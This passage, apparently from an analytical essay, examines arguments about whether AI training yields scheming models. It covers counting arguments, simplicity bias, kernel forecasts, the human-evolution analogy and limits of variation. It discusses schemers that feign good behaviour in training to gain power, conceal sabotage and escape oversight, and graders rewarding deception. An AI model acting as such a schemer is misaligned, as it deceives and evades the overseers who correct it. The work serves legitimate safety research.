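Belrose and Pope nevertheless think worries about hidden objectives rest on a mistake. They defend goal reductionism, the view that a goal is only a way of summarizing patterns of behaviour. They compare the worry to a puzzle the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same prey, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

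This answer does not refute the argument, because a reductionist can restate the inference as the claim that training does not determine behaviour in situations it leaves out. Belrose and Pope accept that two agents with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. The frog's ancestors may never have encountered black pellets flicked across the pond by a child, but whether the frog snaps at them is still a question about behaviour.

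A better objection is that real training data leave little about the objective undetermined. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, expects that swapping one popular optimizer for another would hardly change how nice a language model is, because models get their values mostly from data. With varied enough data, most conflicts between plausible objectives would appear somewhere in training, and the ridge of objectives that fit the data equally well would shrink, as it did when the coin was moved in a few game levels. Pope may well be right about niceness, which comes up constantly in ordinary text, but is less likely to be right about situations that developers cannot safely stage, such as a real opportunity to escape oversight.

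The inference holds whenever two objectives agree throughout training, but it is weak because it doesn't predict the size or direction of the departure.

### Kernel forecasts

The second inference is that a kernel measured before a short fine-tune can be used to predict which behaviours will change. Pope writes, more informally, that the first-order effect of training a model to do X in circumstance Y is to make actions like X more likely in circumstances like Y. This is plausible, but it leaves open what counts as "like". Most people would not consider writing insecure code similar to giving malicious advice, yet training a model to do the first can make it do the second more often.

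Two behaviours count as alike, for a given network at a given moment, if their kernel entry is large and positive. Under this definition, the forecast is reliable for a small enough step.

It is hard to decide how far into training the initial kernel's predictions can be trusted. Suppose the initial kernel predicts that side effect A will grow by 0.02 per unit of training and that side effect B will not grow at all. A grows as predicted, but the kernel changes during training, and B reaches 0.005d² after d units. At d = 1, A is four times as large as B. They are equal at d = 4, and at d = 10, B is two and a half times as large as A. A developer who checked the forecast early would find that it ranked the side effects correctly, and might then trust it for too long.

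The experiments on language models are consistent with this, since early gradients could identify training examples that weakened refusals but did not predict emergent misalignment. Pope is also less confident about second-order effects, particularly when developers train new models on the outputs of current ones. Each new model then has its own kernel, which can't be determined by measuring the old model.

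This inference therefore holds locally, after measurement. A developer has to repeat the measurement as training proceeds, much as breeders have to re-estimate G.

### Simple objectives

Random networks tend to compute simple functions. This supports the prediction that training favours simple objectives only if there is a measure of simplicity that applies to objectives and that training actually follows.

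*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether models will behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes several meanings of simplicity. One is the length of a program, written in a language such as Python, that does what the network does. Another is the number of parameters the network uses to do it. Some people also call a hypothesis simple merely because it was already probable. In that last sense, "training favours simple objectives" is true by definition, so it predicts nothing.

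Which of two functions is simpler can depend on how we measure simplicity. Consider functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Parity, which outputs "yes" when an odd number of inputs are "yes", has a very short program, but changing any input always changes its output. Another function outputs "yes" for only 10 arbitrarily chosen combinations of inputs out of the 128 possible. Specifying it takes about 48 bits, even if we already know that there are 10, but changing one random input in a random combination changes the output at most 16 per cent of the time. Parity is therefore simpler if we measure program length, while the arbitrary function is simpler if we measure how rarely the output changes.

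Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour smooth functions, and that this counts against scheming because a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could scheme undetected. Belrose has added that it would be shocking if networks' simplicity bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. But a trained language model can reverse its answer when a user inserts the word "not", so any preference for smooth functions must be too weak to prevent sharp responses where they help.

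Even with a measure of simplicity, we need to know how simplicity affects training. A simple objective may help only because it leaves more parameters free for earning reward. Alternatively, training may be biased towards simple solutions whether or not they free parameters, as it is towards small-norm solutions in linear models. Carlsmith finds the first account more compelling and estimates how many parameters a simpler objective could save. If 1 per cent of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts like honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model.

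The true saving is probably far smaller, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty whatever its objective. The objective only has to point to a concept that the model already has. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits on average. Carlsmith notes that, at one parameter per bit, even a pointer that took no parameters would save only one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

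If training favors simple objectives only because they use fewer parameters, a difference of 50 bits is negligible. But those 50 bits could matter enormously if training prefers simple solutions for their own sake. Under the simplicity bound with a = 1, they lower the maximum probability of an objective by a factor of about 10¹⁵. We can't say whether simplicity matters for objectives until we know which of these describes training, and we can't determine that from a bound on functions.

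Simplicity alone also leads to odd predictions. Carlsmith points out that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough simplicity bias would produce models with that goal, even if their training involved only gold coins. He doubts this, and expects the goal to have some connection to whatever was prominent in training. Another reason for doubt is that a preference for simplicity helps a network describe the world, where many patterns are simple, but has no similar benefit for goals, since there is usually no true goal to discover.

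A developer could measure how accessible two candidate objectives are to a pretrained model by training one copy towards each, using examples in which the objectives conflict. The objective that takes hold after fewer examples, or with a smaller change in the weights, is more accessible from that starting point. The developer would then predict that training the original model on examples where the objectives agree moves it mostly towards the more accessible one. The result would depend on the model's history, since documents about affordability or about America changed what models learned from the same cheese preferences. The inference therefore does not follow as a general claim, but a version of it could hold for a particular model once accessibility has been measured.

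### Counting possible schemers

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. To perform well without scheming, the model must have as its goal the coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as performing well in training is a promising way to gain power and power would help it achieve that goal. Far more goals lead to good performance through scheming than without it. According to this argument, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

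Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He doesn't accept it as it stands, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select each model that earns high reward, when training may be biased toward one class of models over another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we know that Bob ate out, the ratio is some evidence that he ate Chinese food. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant.

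The counting argument that influences Carlsmith is the "hazy" one. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless we have a strong reason to think that training avoids it. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get raises, since that would require one peculiar goal. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. Taking other considerations into account as well, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own training and has had standard training on varied long tasks.

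Belrose and Pope argue against both versions with a parody. A network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and a function that fits the examples can give any of these answers to each remaining problem. A function picked at random from those that fit will get only about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. The counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but real networks trained this way do generalize.

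They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord across a circle and ask how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The question has no definite answer until we specify how the chord is chosen. The probability is a third if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, a half if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and a quarter if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens such reasoning to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because so few of the possible ones work.

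In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes defends counting but changes what we count. He argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A short specification leaves a program's remaining bits free to take any value, so a great many complete programs contain it. Similarly, a simple function occupies a large share of a network's parameter space. If we count parameter settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalize at least some of the time, and the parody no longer refutes counting in general.

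Under this reply, the method still works but the conclusion no longer follows, because each goal now needs a weight. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ goals that lead to scheming and one, with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, that does not. If each scheming goal has a weight of 2⁻¹³⁰, their total weight is 2⁻³⁰, and the single goal is about a thousand times more likely than all of them combined. If each has a weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰, scheming is about a thousand times more likely. A difference of 20 bits in the weight per goal reverses the result, and none of the arguments on either side measures these weights.

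Biologists who study RNA have the same problem and can solve it by sampling sequences. Counting the possible shapes barely helps predict which will evolve, because most sequences fold into a few shapes.

A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argues that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable measure. The author replies that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as clever as a mouse, very few would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals generally have legs, because selection made legs common. A small share of the possibilities therefore need not mean a small probability. But the example doesn't show that training will favour honesty. Legs helped animals in the environments that selected them, whereas a schemer and an honest model may behave identically in training.

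Carlsmith similarly argues that if schemers outnumber non-schemers by 2¹⁰⁰ to one and each gradient step at least halves the remaining possibilities, selection could overcome the non-schemers' disadvantage in a hundred steps. A large training run has many more steps than that. But the steps must distinguish schemers from non-schemers. If both produce the same outputs, a million steps might leave the ratio unchanged.

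Schemers may differ from other models in the extra thinking they have to do. They need to work out that good performance serves their goal, and to keep checking whether it is time to act. If they sabotage their developers' work in the meantime, they must also conceal it. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra thinking outweighs any advantage of having a simpler goal. Developers might increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, and setting traps that look like chances to escape.

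Belrose and Pope also object that counting goals assumes a network has a slot for a goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever fills it. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes plans for operations and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect the system to choose plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than a clever plot to prevent lawsuits. The example shows that an internal score need not act as a goal. It is less reassuring about a system that plans flexibly towards an outcome it represents, as people do when they book a flight to reach a city.

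They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The failure of the counting argument does not justify a figure that low, because it removes a reason to expect scheming without providing evidence against it. The success of networks on new examples does not count strongly against schemers either, because a schemer also generalizes, by pursuing the same goal everywhere. Someone who knew nothing about how networks generalize could also reasonably have followed the hazy argument, given overfitting a substantial probability, and revised it after seeing the results.

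Many goals lead to scheming, which is a reason to take it seriously as a hypothesis but does not show that it is likely. Estimating how likely it is requires evidence about what training favours.

### Humans and genetic fitness

The most famous argument from evolution starts with inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives. Evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness, but humans do not explicitly pursue it, as their use of contraception shows. So, according to the argument, if developers optimize a model for human values, we shouldn't expect the model to explicitly pursue those either. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* summarizes the argument this way before disputing it.

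Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the biological argument in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds suited a world of near-starvation, and people still follow them in a world of cheap chocolate, without calculating reproductive success before they eat. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), his colleague Nate Soares distinguishes the fairly uncontroversial claim that people trade fitness off against other values from a stronger claim about AI. He argues that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

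Yudkowsky and Soares later used the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a critical response, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they claim that methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. The response objects that they rely on an extended metaphor and offer no theory that data could refute. Part of their case does not need the metaphor, though. The book's online supplement explains that an AI may steer towards something it was not trained for because there are many ways to perform well in training, which is again the argument from identical training actions.

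Pope's main objection is that evolution did not train human values directly. It shaped genes, which build a brain that learns, along with circuitry that makes some experiences rewarding. Most of the optimization then happens through the brain's own learning. At two updates a second, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes roughly one per generation and loses nearly everything the individual learned. Evolution also can't correct a child's learning when the child starts to learn something that will reduce its fitness.

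Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as products of separate training runs in different environments. Someone who grows up with chocolate learns to want it because eating it activates the brain's reward circuitry. Modern people are therefore a poor example of a system that behaves well in training and badly in deployment. To repeat evolution's result by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Pope considers this an absurd design even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

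The objection is sound when the human case is used as an estimate. Human desires differ greatly from genetic fitness, but we can infer little from this about how far a model's goals will differ from its training objective when gradient descent adjusts its behaviour directly, millions of times, and developers can add examples where it goes wrong. Pope thinks learning within a human life is a better comparison, though he calls this a very low bar.

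However, a model without an inner learner can still fail, because gradient descent also does not take into account how a model achieves its results. It changes parameters according to their effect on the loss, regardless of whether an action came from honesty, habit or a wish to please the grader. For example, the linear policy that scored perfectly by relying mostly on the end of the level had no inner learner.

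*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* objects instead that the first premise is only loose shorthand. This fits Lande's equation, in which fitness enters only through β. Nothing in the equation requires organisms to want fitness, and the same is true of the loss in training. A model that doesn't want a low loss hasn't failed. Most developers want it to care about whatever the loss is supposed to stand for, not about the loss itself. Human evolution provides no example of this, because nobody chose fitness to stand for something else.

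This argument is not about genetic constraint, which concerns the variation available to selection. A shortage of variation may have contributed, since no early human had the concept of a gene, and a desire for genetic fitness could hardly arise without it. (Language models read about reward and about what their developers intend, so they probably have both concepts.) But people could have ended up with a taste for sugar even if variation had been unlimited. Where sweet food was nearly always nourishing, simply liking it would have worked about as well as calculating fitness, and with less thought.

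Constraint also does not predict which direction errors will take. Training a model to be polite might make it more or less honest, depending on the sign of a kernel entry, and either would be a correlated response. Human indifference to genetic fitness is therefore not evidence that kernels matter. Nor can we infer that models will acquire bad objectives from the fact that stickleback evolution aligns with the main direction of genetic variance.

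Human evolution shows that an optimization process can produce agents with aims of their own. It does not follow that training will generally do the same in models without evidence that it shares the features of evolution that produced this result.

### Scarce variation as a safeguard

If genetic constraint can keep a population from evolving a trait that selection favours, perhaps a similar constraint can keep a model from learning a dangerous objective. A developer might find that the model almost never reasons about seizing power, or that the kernel entries between ordinary tasks and such behaviour are tiny, and conclude that training will not produce it.

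The scaling of fruit fly wings looked like an absolute constraint until artificial selection changed it, so a trait's absence doesn't show that selection can't produce it.

Whether a small kernel entry keeps a dangerous strategy from growing depends on what else could satisfy the reward. Suppose a benign skill *a* and a dangerous strategy *b* both start at zero and add to a score, *a* + *b*, that training pushes towards 1. If *b*'s kernel entry is one hundredth as large as *a*'s, gradient descent raises *a* 100 times as fast as *b*, and training ends with *a* at about 0.99 and *b* at about 0.01. *b* stays small because the growth in *a* brings the score to its target, after which the gradient on *b* is zero.

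Now suppose the benign skill cannot rise above 0.9, perhaps because the grader gives the last tenth of its reward only to answers that deceive it. Training continues to strengthen the dangerous strategy after the benign skill reaches its limit. If the kernel entries are 1 and 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the remaining error halves about every 690 steps. After another 5,000 steps, b has nearly reached 0.1, ten times its level in the first case, even though its kernel entry never changed. If the kernel grows with b, as in deep linear networks, the later part of the rise will be faster.

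Carlsmith's calculation about selection therefore applies in both directions. If a hundred informative steps can overcome odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one in favour of schemers, a hundred informative steps that favour schemers can overcome equally long odds against them. A low starting probability of schemers provides little protection once training consistently rewards them.

An exact zero would give better protection, but it is hard to establish. Under plain gradient descent, a kernel entry of zero means only that a small step on the present task does not move the behaviour, and training on something else may change that. In reinforcement learning, an action the model never samples earns no reward, but a test with a few thousand samples would usually miss a one-in-a-million action that a long training run would probably sample.

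A developer can therefore take reassurance from constraint locally, for a short run, if the dangerous behaviour starts out rare, has a small kernel entry and earns no more reward than the benign alternatives. The last condition is the hardest to check, because it requires knowing how the grader would reward outputs the model has not yet produced. Developers could have people or other models search for unwanted high-scoring answers before the model has thousands of training steps to find them.
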